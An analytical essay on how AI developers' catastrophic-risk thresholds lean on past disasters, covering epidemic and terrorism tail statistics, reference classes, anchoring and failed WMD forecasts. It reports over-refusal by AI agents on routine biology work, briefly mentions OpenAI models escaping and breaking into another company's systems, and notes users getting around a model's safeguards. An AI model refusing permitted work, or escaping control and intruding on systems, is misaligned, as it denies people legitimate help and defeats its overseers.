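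Righetti compared his result with OpenAI's definition of severe harm. He valued the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $8.75 million each, a figure the US government uses for disaster planning, for a total of roughly $100 billion. He concluded that models with these capabilities would meet OpenAI's definition. But his $100 billion is an annual average that already accounts for the small chance of an epidemic, while OpenAI's "hundreds of billions of dollars" describes the damage once a disaster has happened. Any epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would meet that definition, however unlikely it was, and OpenAI does not state what probability of such an event it would tolerate.

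Anthropic came closest to converting a test result into a risk when it set thresholds for its 2025 planning trial. An uplift of 2.8 times marked acceptable risk, and 5 times marked significant added risk. These thresholds make sense only with some starting level of risk in mind, because 2.8 times a negligible risk is still negligible. They also depend on how much an uplift in the trial would raise real-world risk. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed thought a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would about double the chance of an outbreak. If the same held for written plans, which nobody has tested, Anthropic's threshold for significant added risk would correspond to an increase in that chance from 0.3% a year to roughly 0.7%.

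## Do past disasters make the danger look too small?

The estimates of expected deaths use the size of past epidemics, so they are too low if future epidemics could be larger than the past suggests. This is a real risk when people treat the worst event so far as the worst possible. Some other arguments that past disasters make the danger look too small are weaker or apply to only a few thresholds.

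### The largest event so far is not a ceiling

Epidemics vary in size far more than people vary in height. The tallest person in a town is rarely even a quarter taller than average. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. Their median death toll was 76,000, but the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death alone killed about 137.5 million people, nearly two fifths of the total for all 72. Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed.

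If *n* comparable events have happened and the conditions behind them stay the same, the next event is as likely as any earlier one to be the largest of all *n* + 1. Its chance of breaking the record is therefore 1/(*n* + 1), or 1 in 73 after 72 epidemics. The chance that at least one of the next *k* events breaks the record is *k*/(*n* + *k*), or 50% over another 72 epidemics.

This holds for heights as well as for epidemics. The difference is in how far the new record exceeds the old one. In a power law, the simplest heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a size *x* falls as a power of *x*:

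*P(size > x) = (m/x)^a*

Here *m* is the smallest size the law covers and *a* is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. If *a* is 1.5, events above ten times a given size are about 32 times rarer than events above that size. Events that break a record *M* follow the same law, starting from *M*, so their average size is:

*average size of a record-breaking event = M × a/(a − 1)*

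With an exponent of 1.5, a record-breaking event averages three times the old record. Half of these events are less than 1.6 times the old record, but a few enormous ones pull up the average. If the exponent is 1 or less, the average is infinite, so the average of the recorded events keeps growing as more occur.

Published exponents are easy to misread because some researchers give the exponent of the probability density, which describes how likely sizes close to *x* are. This density exponent is 1 larger than the tail exponent. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a density exponent of 2.4 for attacks that killed at least ten people. The tail exponent is therefore 1.4, and a record-breaking attack would, on average, be 3.5 times as large as the old record. Anyone who mistook 2.4 for the tail exponent would calculate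 an average of only 1.7 times the old record.

Cirillo and Taleb instead report a tail index, which is 1 divided by the tail exponent. Their index of 1.62 for epidemics gives an exponent of about 0.62, too low for a finite average. Since no disease can kill more people than are alive, they call the average only "apparently" infinite and adjust their calculation for the size of the world's population. They estimate that epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths kill 20.1 million people on average, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record.

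### What the record implied about 11 September

Clauset and Woodard tested whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a freak event. They took a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people according to their data. The largest remaining attack, a truck bombing in Iraq in 2007, killed about 500.

They then fitted several distributions to the remaining attacks. Under the power law, each attack had about a 1 in 37,000 chance of killing at least 2,749 people. Across 13,274 attacks, the chance of at least one that deadly was about 30%. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve, gave 11%. The highest estimate, from a power law with a flexible starting point, was 35%.

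The result was similar when they used only data up to 1998. Three years beforehand, an analyst could therefore have calculated that an attack more than five times as deadly as any in the database was a realistic possibility, though not where or how it would happen. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007), Clauset, Young and Gleditsch had already argued that very large attacks come from the same distribution as small ones, and that models with thin tails would greatly underestimate future casualties.

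### How far to trust these exponents

Such estimates are weak mainly because very few events lie in the part of the tail that matters. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed Cirillo and Taleb's 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite average, could fit them equally well. Data simulated from it looked just like the real data. The historical list is also badly incomplete, with only one epidemic, the Black Death, between 735 and 1485.

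A log-normal distribution can still produce events far larger than any on record, so Corral's objection is about how much larger they are likely to be. In *Moments of undersampled distributions*, Corral (2024) calculated the average death toll of epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people. The results ranged from 2.7 million to 30 million, depending on what was assumed about the extreme end of the tail, and we can't tell from the data which is right. Corral also criticised Cirillo and Taleb's adjustment for world population because it makes an epidemic that kills nearly everyone implausibly likely.

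The exponent for terrorism is no more certain. *Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution* (2024) cites exponents from 1.37 to 5.21 for conflicts and terrorism around the world. If these are density exponents, as is usual in this field, a record-breaking event would average only 1.3 times the old record under the highest exponent and have no finite average under the lowest. According to *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009), the power law also fails when researchers separate attacks by region or tactic. A worldwide exponent may therefore reveal little about one kind of attack by one kind of group, which is what a company's threat model describes. In their *Rejoinder* (2014), Clauset and Woodard called it a puzzle that the global pattern was so regular when individual attacks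 depend so much on circumstances.

The conditions that produce disasters also change. Clauset and Woodard's database contains 180 deadly attacks from 1999 and 3,555 from 2006, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan account for much of the increase. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) found that the rate of epidemics had varied widely over four centuries. It estimated that the yearly probability of an extreme epidemic could as much as triple in the coming decades, because environmental change is increasing the number of diseases that reach people from animals.

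These uncertainties do not make Anthropic's threshold wrong, because weapons with consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19 include much worse ones. But the possibility of much worse disasters matters when somebody uses a threshold to estimate expected deaths. Forecasters put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, which implies at least 300 expected deaths a year. If such epidemics killed 14 million people on average, like the recorded ones above 200,000 deaths, there would be 42,000 expected deaths a year. That average may be too high for a modern epidemic because it includes the Black Death, which struck people who had no antibiotics, but 300 expected deaths a year is almost certainly much too low.

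### Survivors cannot have an extinction in their record

No one can find human extinction in the historical record, because no one would survive it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes people underestimate the risk of any catastrophe that could have wiped them out.

Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a gigantic volcanic eruption that has a 1 in 2 chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving. Out of a thousand planets in this situation, 500 would have an eruption, and 50 of those would still have inhabitants afterwards. The 500 planets without an eruption would also be inhabited, so only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. The researchers concluded that the true probability is 5.5 times what the survivors would estimate. If nobody could survive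 a catastrophe, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, however high the risk.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that this overlooks the evidence from the survivors' own existence. If deadly eruptions were frequent, there would probably be no survivors, so a long history suggests that deadly eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel, so the recorded frequency is a fair guide to the real one.

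A longer history makes the reply easier to see. Suppose a thousand dangerous planets each have a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption in each period, and a thousand safer planets each have a 1 in 11 chance. After ten periods, about 39 of the safer planets, but only about one of the dangerous ones, will still have inhabitants and exactly one eruption in their past. People who find one eruption in ten periods should therefore conclude that they almost certainly live on a safer planet, where the real rate of 1 in 11 is close to the recorded rate of 1 in 10.

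Thomas's reply seems right, but it assumes that people should reason about chances in the ordinary way even when the outcome affects how many people exist, and Thomas expects some people to dispute this. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, took the selection effect more seriously but found it small in most of their models. They concluded from humanity's survival for at least 200,000 years that the annual risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If the risk had been much higher, most of the few species that survived long enough to study their own past would have reached that point quickly, and would see a shorter history than humanity's.

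The essay *A pin and a balloon* extends the argument to unprecedented events. If humanity has survived so far by luck, the world may be more fragile than it looks, and something new could break it more easily. That would be relevant to AI, but the argument assumes this hidden luck, which Thomas gives reasons to doubt.

For most thresholds the dispute makes no difference, because events like the COVID-19 pandemic or the NotPetya cyberattack leave many people alive to record them. It could matter for the "existential threats" in Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk, but even there the bigger problem is that the record is short. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that their reassuring result does not cover risks that our ancestors never faced. If the chance of an AI catastrophe had been one in three every year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, humanity would still have had about a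 20% chance of avoiding one for the first four years.

### Limits that a model might remove

Past attackers were people, and few of them had the skill to use unusual weapons. If AI models make attackers more numerous or more capable, past attacks will be a poor guide to future ones.

Numbers alone could make a large difference. Clauset and Woodard forecast the chance of at least one attack as deadly as the one on New York between 2012 and 2021. They assumed that the distribution of sizes would stay the same and varied only the number of deadly attacks:

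| Deadly attacks per year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 82% | 64% |

The three distributions give different levels of risk, but in all of them the risk rises steeply with the number of attacks, even though no attacker becomes more skilled.

Clauset and Woodard also found that unconventional weapons have a heavier tail than guns, knives and explosives. But chemical and biological attacks contributed little to the overall risk, because attacks of every size were rare. If an AI model made such attacks common, they would still have a heavy tail and could add more to the risk. This is the best reason to think that the small death toll from past biological attacks could understate the danger.

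Models have reduced these limits more in some fields than in others. In cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra produced working attacks on hardened software within hours and without human ideas, so expert labour is no longer as scarce as it was when NotPetya spread. In biology, the largest laboratory trial found no clear advantage for novices who used mid-2025 models. Defenders can also use these models, and the historical record reflects only the defences that existed at the time.

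The capability thresholds partly account for this argument, because they concern how much a model adds to an attacker's skill. It is a stronger objection to estimates that use the historical number of attackers and change only their chance of success.

### Harm spread over many events

The single-incident rule in California's and New York's laws excludes a long series of small crimes, so it could also leave out a large part of the danger. Murray and colleagues estimated that AI increased the expected loss most for phishing, where the total presumably comes from many separate thefts.

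There is good reason to treat very large incidents separately. Cirillo and Taleb object to comparing epidemics with car accidents because infections can multiply, unlike car accidents. Road deaths in a large country change fairly little from year to year, so the authorities can see whether their policies are working. Rising fraud losses also give warning of a problem. But an epidemic may already be a disaster by the time there is a clear sign of a problem.

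This justifies a special rule for single incidents, but only if somebody also tracks the harm from small ones. Meta's and OpenAI's cyber thresholds cover some of that harm, so it is mainly the state laws that miss it.

### Only the routes that somebody foresaw

Companies usually start setting a threshold by imagining how a disaster could happen, and past disasters are an obvious source of ideas. A list of dangers made this way will leave out those that resemble nothing in the past. Collman, Rogero and Brewer made this criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (April 2025), which reviewed the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had at the time. The paper is part of a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk.

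Collman and colleagues compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A careful person avoids the mines that a detector finds, improves the detector, and takes precautions against the mines it will miss. They found that most frameworks tried to address known dangers and some supported research to discover more, but almost none allowed for dangers that nobody had identified.

Google DeepMind based its thresholds on the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and the minimum set of abilities a model would need for them. Collman and colleagues object that there may be no such minimum, because different abilities can lead to the same result. A model might use detailed practical knowledge of biology to help somebody make a dangerous pathogen, or it might use a general ability to plan and delegate. Abilities also tend to improve together, so a model that crosses a listed threshold may cross an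 unlisted one at the same time.

Collman and colleagues found a contradiction in Anthropic's March 2025 policy. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any threat model with a substantial risk, but it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough. They argue that poor understanding is a reason to assume a wide range of possible risk, and that a company may leave out a danger only if it can show that the danger is small.

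The escape of OpenAI's models during the Hugging Face incident partly supports them. OpenAI already had thresholds for hacking ability, but it was still only researching how models might undermine safeguards. It had foreseen that danger in general terms but had not yet decided what level would require action.

Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the total risk, including risk from unknown routes, and to state how much they would accept. They concede that the estimate may be a guess, but argue that others could then criticise it. This would make a company's assumptions clearer, though it might not constrain the company much. Forecasters' estimates for a well-defined kind of epidemic already differed by a factor of 200, and estimates for dangers nobody can describe would surely differ more.

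### The answer depends on the comparison

Any future event can be compared with many classes of past events, and each class suggests a different probability. This is the reference class problem. For example, an epidemic that somebody caused with a model's help could be grouped with past epidemics, terrorist attacks or misuses of new technology. The worst epidemics have killed tens of millions of people, while biological attacks by terrorists have killed very few.

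The estimated rate of catastrophes also depends on how a catastrophe is defined. Since 1500, eleven wars, famines and epidemics have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. If the minimum is 10%, the rate falls to about 0.2% a year. COVID-19 reached neither level. No new technology has caused a catastrophe of this size, so a forecaster who counted only technological disasters would start from a rate of zero.

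Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, applied many reference classes to one question, the chance that AI more capable than people causes human extinction. The results below are for a period of fifty years:

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff estimated | Weighted average | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other alleged extinction threats | Chance of extinction from asteroids, bioterrorism and similar dangers | 0.005% | 0.056% |
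| AI systems so far | Chance of killing everyone, extrapolated from AI incidents | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that an invention causes extinction | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| A newly dominant intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% | 67% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. Estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes were combined. Freitas-Groff described the work as a rough exercise that required many subjective judgements.

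The estimate in the row on inventions depends heavily on how one counts past inventions. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate comes mostly from Freitas-Groff's starting assumption. Under that assumption, if *n* inventions have caused no extinctions, the chance that the next one will is 0.5/(*n* + 1). Grouping past inventions into seven broad categories gives about 6%, while counting eighty separate inventions gives 0.6%.

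Critics call arguments of this kind "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with another comparison. Freitas-Groff replies that some reference classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. Naming the past disaster behind a threshold likewise shows which comparison the threshold relies on. If a company names COVID-19, outsiders can object that an engineered disease might behave differently, which they cannot do if the company cites only unnamed "reference scenarios".

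### Do the anchors bias the people who use them?

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate too close to a number one has just seen, even an irrelevant one. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Expertise does not reliably prevent anchoring. In a 2006 study by Birte Englich and colleagues, German legal professionals chose longer sentences for the same offence after rolling a high number with loaded dice.

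COVID-19 could have a similar effect on people who assess biological risks. Someone who starts from its 7 million deaths and adjusts too little would underestimate a disease that could kill 100 million. But the same starting point would raise the estimate of someone who had been thinking of the anthrax letters, so anchoring does not always make the danger look smaller. Freitas-Groff counts anchoring as a reason to use reference classes, since people who will anchor on something anyway may as well anchor on a realistic number.

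These experiments did not involve safety thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not report in their frameworks whether they have tested for the effect. Righetti acknowledged that the experts who reviewed his estimate of deaths from bioterrorism might have anchored on it, because they had read his draft first, but his study could not separate anchoring from real agreement. A simple, direct test would be to ask two groups of biosecurity experts how many deaths a new weapon might cause, after reminding one group of COVID-19 and the other of the anthrax letters. If the first group gave much higher answers, the disaster chosen to describe a threshold would also be influencing experts' assessments of the danger.

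## Do past disasters make the danger look too large?

Comparisons with COVID-19 can raise or lower estimates of the danger, since the pandemic killed more than a million times as many people as the 2001 anthrax letters. Sceptics have several other reasons to think that AI companies exaggerate, as officials did in similar earlier warnings. Most of their arguments are stronger for biological weapons than for computer attacks.

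### The worst event as the measure

Nobody is known to have released the virus behind COVID-19 on purpose. Scientists still disagree about whether it came from animals or escaped from a laboratory, but neither would be an attack. Biological attacks by terrorists have killed few people or none, and such attacks are rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an overview from early 2026, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University puts the number of biological attacks in all of history at fewer than a couple of dozen.

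American officials used extreme comparisons long before AI companies did. *The Clock Is Ticking* (2009), a report by the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, cites a projection that a single release of anthrax could kill more Americans than the Second World War, in which about 400,000 Americans died. By comparison, the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people.

Neither the death toll of COVID-19 nor that of a typical biological attack is a good estimate of what the next attack would do. Suppose that 99 of every 100 attacks kill five people and the other one kills 7 million, the toll of COVID-19. The average is about 70,000 deaths per attack. Multiplying the chance of any biological attack by the toll of COVID-19 would therefore overestimate the expected deaths a hundredfold, while using the typical toll would underestimate them by a factor of about 14,000.

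Readers overestimate the danger when they take the size of a harm as a sign of how likely it is. Anthropic's threshold does not contain this error, because it specifies only which weapons count. The criticism that past disasters make the danger look too large also applies to few thresholds, since most don't refer to a past disaster.

### Every step has to work

A vivid outcome draws attention away from the steps that must succeed first. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its scenario only added a condition to the first group's.

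It is easy to make the same mistake about biological weapons. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that AI may lower some information barriers, but they point out that an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. An attack has eight steps, and a group has a 60% chance of completing each one:

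| Invented case | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each step, no model | 1.7% |
| One attempt at each step; a model raises three of the steps to 90% | 5.7% |
| Up to three attempts at each step, no model | 59% |

Even with the model, the attack fails about 94% of the time, so the sceptics are right that success remains unlikely. But capability thresholds concern what a model adds, and this model more than triples the chance of success.

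The main weakness of the many-steps argument, shown in the last row, is that a patient group can try again. Real attackers probably fall between the first row and the last. In biology a late failure can ruin earlier work, and every repeat costs money and gives the police another chance to catch the group. The steps are also connected, because a group that has managed the first five is probably better than average and so more likely to manage the sixth.

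The argument also depends on a model helping with only a few of the steps. Jasper Götting of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio told the publication Transformer that the operational side of such an attack is less well understood than the laboratory side, which most tests cover.

In computer attacks, a failed attempt usually sets the attacker back little, and a model can carry out many of the steps itself. GPT-6 Astra broke into a current browser in 41 hours without any ideas from humans. The Cloud Security Alliance warns in *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* that many defences work only by making an attack slow and tedious, which fails against a model that doesn't tire. But Claude Mythos Preview stalled in a British government test on simulated industrial control systems. The Alliance adds that the model might succeed if its user supplied the knowledge of such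 systems that it lacked.

### Hands-on skill

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose earlier work compared Aum Shinrikyo with state weapons programmes, applies her findings to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She notes that people have predicted since the 1980s that one new technology after another would make biological weapons easy for amateurs. She argues that these predictions confuse written instructions with tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing the work and often cannot put into words.

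Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. The institute that designed it sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the staff there still could not produce it. They made progress only when the designers came to work with them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years. The whole effort took five years, and the final weapon differed from the original.

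Ouagrham-Gormley adds that some of this knowledge belongs to a team rather than to any one member, and disappears when the team splits up. Such knowledge is especially hard to build up in secret programmes, because the measures that hide them also stop people from learning from each other. She expects AI to help experts diagnose problems, but expects that they will still have to do the experiments. In her view, beginners cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong.

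Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb, and they examine past efforts to document how scientists produce contagious viruses. They conclude from these cases that a language model can put into words much of what makes a technical project succeed. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center similarly predicts that models will substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire.

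SecureBio's results support this reply. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio designed to require hands-on knowledge. Transformer reports Götting's explanation that people may call knowledge tacit because they, unlike a model, cannot remember so many scattered facts without years of practice.

The case each side cites most differs from the danger in dispute. The Norwegian made explosives, and Aum Shinrikyo's record suggests that success in chemistry is weak evidence of success in biology. Stepnogorsk was a factory supplying an army, while the scenario Righetti analysed involves a very small group starting an epidemic, so the Soviet delays may make that group's task look harder than it is. The largest laboratory trial with novices is more relevant, and it found no clear advantage from using the models of mid-2025. The evidence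 on novices therefore favours Ouagrham-Gormley, at least for those models. It is less reassuring about trained people, who can judge a model's advice. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices.

### Motive

American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, according to Transformer. At that rate, about 250,000 people have earned one since 2001, and none of them is known to have carried out a deadly biological attack in the United States. Evidently, many people have the skill but no motive to use it for harm.

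Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that past disasters make the danger look too small. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that there may be many malicious people of ordinary ability, and that if AI gives them an easy way to kill millions, one of them will eventually use it. The rarity of attacks by people with biology doctorates is weak evidence against this, because it shows only that such people rarely want to kill. Mass shooters, for instance, seldom have any particular expertise.

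The companies' own monitoring provides some evidence of intent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The headline of the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) describes the efforts only as "possible". Such cases suggest that some people want to try. They are much weaker evidence that anybody was close to succeeding, since a company can see a user's questions but not whether the user has a laboratory or what happens in it.

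### Warnings that did not come true

In December 2008, the US commission warned in its main report, *World at Risk*, that "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. In *Statement of Senator Bob Graham*, the commission's chairman told the Senate that the forecast covered nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The Director of National Intelligence publicly agreed with the forecast.

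No terrorist attack with such a weapon caused mass deaths in those five years. The worst chemical attack of the period killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus in August 2013, but the United States and its allies blamed the Syrian government rather than terrorists. In April 2013 a man in Mississippi mailed letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator, but nobody died.

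Whether the ricin letters fulfilled the forecast depends on what counts as an attack, which the commission did not define. One of its members, Henry Sokolski, said that the forecast rested on a government estimate that would count a single letter that killed "one or several people", according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. Newspapers reported the forecast as a warning of catastrophe, but in Sokolski's account it also covered events smaller than the anthrax letters. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* criticized the commission at the time for never explaining how it arrived at "more likely than not".

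The estimates in a 2005 survey are easier to check. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, asked 85 security experts he had chosen to estimate the risk of attacks with weapons of mass destruction. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, later found that none of the attacks had happened.

| What the experts estimated in 2005 | Median | Average | Outcome |
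|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 29.2% | None |
| Biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths within ten years | 20% | 32.6% | None |
| Chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths within ten years | 15% | 30.5% | None |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city within ten years | 40% | 39.8% | None |
| New nuclear-armed countries within ten years | 4 | 4.0 | One, North Korea |
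| New nuclear-armed countries within twenty years | 6 | 7.5 | One, North Korea |

The chemical row is debatable because bombers in Iraq killed dozens of people in 2007 using trucks carrying chlorine, although most of the victims died from the explosions rather than the gas.

When a forecast gives an event a low probability, the event's failure to happen is only weak evidence against the forecast. On average, the experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within five years at 16.4%. If that had been the true risk in every five-year period since 2005, the chance of twenty years without an attack would still have been about even. Booker and colleagues updated the ten-year nuclear estimate to account for a decade without an attack, and the average fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

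Lugar also suggested that the combined risk of all four kinds of attack was as high as 50% over five years. That estimate matches what happened much less well, because it implies only about a 6% chance of four five-year periods in a row without an attack.

The forecasts of new nuclear powers are the clearest evidence that these experts tended to overestimate, because the answers were numbers of countries and not small probabilities. Only three of the 63 who answered the twenty-year question expected fewer than two new nuclear states. Booker and colleagues also noticed that far more experts gave probabilities in the fifties than in the forties or sixties, which suggests that many answered 50%. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know, and for a rare event such answers probably pull the average up. Lugar had warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but most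 later documents that cited it omitted the warning.

Governments did tighten laboratory security, but in October 2009 the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism wrote that government action had not kept pace with the threat. The commission could therefore hardly defend its forecast by saying that it was conditional and that governments had acted in time.

All this is a good reason to give less weight to round, unexplained probabilities from security experts. It is a weaker reason to doubt the recent forecasts of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, on which superforecasters roughly agreed with the experts. At their median of 0.3% a year, there is a 94% chance of twenty years without such an epidemic, so twenty years without one would not show that the forecast was too high.

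### What a false alarm costs

Companies that treat a capability threshold as reached whenever they cannot rule it out will sometimes restrict a model that is not dangerous. Claude Opus 4 may be an example, although the laboratory trial that later included it was too small to prove that the model was not dangerous.

The people harmed by false alarms are mostly researchers. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes a test with 61 routine tasks, which specialists adapted from published research, and 46 invented tasks that conceal a biological hazard. Depending on the model and its setup, AI agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. When the testers simply asked for the work, models refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from automatic filters that act before the model has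 reasoned about the task.

Models also differ widely in what they refuse. In *RefusalBench*, Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic gave 19 leading models identical biology prompts in May 2026 and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Three models failed to refuse even prompts that the researchers thought every model should refuse. A scientist or an attacker can therefore often get from one model what another withholds. In *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research*, a researcher describes how one model refused to help design a vaccine and the Chinese model DeepSeek then did the work, and asks whether the first refusal had reduced any risk.

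Similar complaints come from other fields. In June 2026, Anthropic apologised for hidden limits on Claude Fable 5's help with AI research. It made the limits visible, but told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined its filters. In cybersecurity, Saxe's *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* compares restrictions on models like Mythos with the US government's attempts to control encryption in the 1990s.

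These results do not measure how much harm the "cannot rule out" rule itself causes. A company would filter some biology requests even if it knew exactly what its model could do, and a badly built filter blocks harmless work under any rule. The benchmarks also count only refusals and do not measure whether those refusals delay vaccines or leave software unrepaired.

Developers can defend the rule by arguing that a false alarm costs much less than a miss. When Anthropic activated the protections for Opus 4, it also argued that acting early would let it learn from experience and reduce the burden on users over time. The basic reasoning fits in one line:

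*take precautions if p × L > (1 − p) × C*

Here *p* is the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, *L* is the expected loss that the precautions would prevent if it does, and *C* is the cost of the precautions if it doesn't. If *L* is a hundred times *C*, precautions are worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 1%. When a company can't rule out the ability, *p* will usually be higher than that.

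But *L* is only the loss that the precautions prevent, which can be much smaller than the whole catastrophe. If attackers can turn to other models, so that the precautions prevent only a tenth as much loss, *p* has to exceed about 9%. The large differences between models in *RefusalBench* make this a serious objection, though it is weaker for a model that is far ahead of its rivals. Also, unless someone estimates *L* and *C*, the defence could justify any restriction by pointing to a sufficiently terrible outcome.

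### The sceptics after the results of 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan first set out their position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI with electricity and the internet and argued that people can keep control of it without drastic policies. Critics attacked this comparison, for example in the essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology*. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the economic effects but not of the cyber and biological risks, and they replied in their May 2026 essay.

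In that essay, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that AI poses misuse risks. They also concede that attackers, unlike businesses, don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt a new technology, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are in real danger. But they object to governments restricting what companies may release, because such restrictions anticipate harm that may never come and burden people who have done nothing wrong. The restrictions also gain little time, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather governments strengthened defences that work against any attacker, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

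For cybersecurity, they relied on the precedent of automated tools that have found software flaws far faster than people for years. Anybody could download these tools, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did. Events in the following months weakened this comparison. The older tools find flaws, but Astra planned and completed whole attacks on hardened software. OpenAI's models had also broken into another company's systems during the summer, which no flaw-finding tool has done on its own.

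Defenders may eventually have the advantage. Ahmad (2026), in *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat*, considers Mythos Preview a real danger but one that doesn't change the basic rules of security. Lahav, in *The End-State Fallacy*, objects that the long run is a poor guide to the next few years, when AI is improving attacks faster than defences. Lahav runs Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, but Irregular's results for Astra fit the claim.

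The sceptics' case has weakened less in biology, at least as it applies to beginners. Anthropic's growing uncertainty about its newest models concerns their use by trained teams, which the novice trials did not test.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about restrictions was tested in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 after a White House directive. Officials feared that users could get around its safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic replied that other models, including some that anyone can download, could do the same things, according to PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. If Anthropic was right, switching off one model inconvenienced its users and removed little danger, much as they would have predicted. But the public would also already have had access to the abilities that alarmed the officials.

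## What else could a threshold rest on?

Past disasters can make the danger look too small or too large, so some researchers, regulators and companies would base thresholds on something else. The main alternatives are a limit on the probability of harm, a level of risk that a public body chooses, and a safety argument that the developer has to defend. All of them remove the named disaster from the threshold. History still affects the decision because it provides most of the evidence for judging how likely the harm is.

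### A limit on probability

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make a detailed case for risk thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. One of their examples is a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They don't specify either number.

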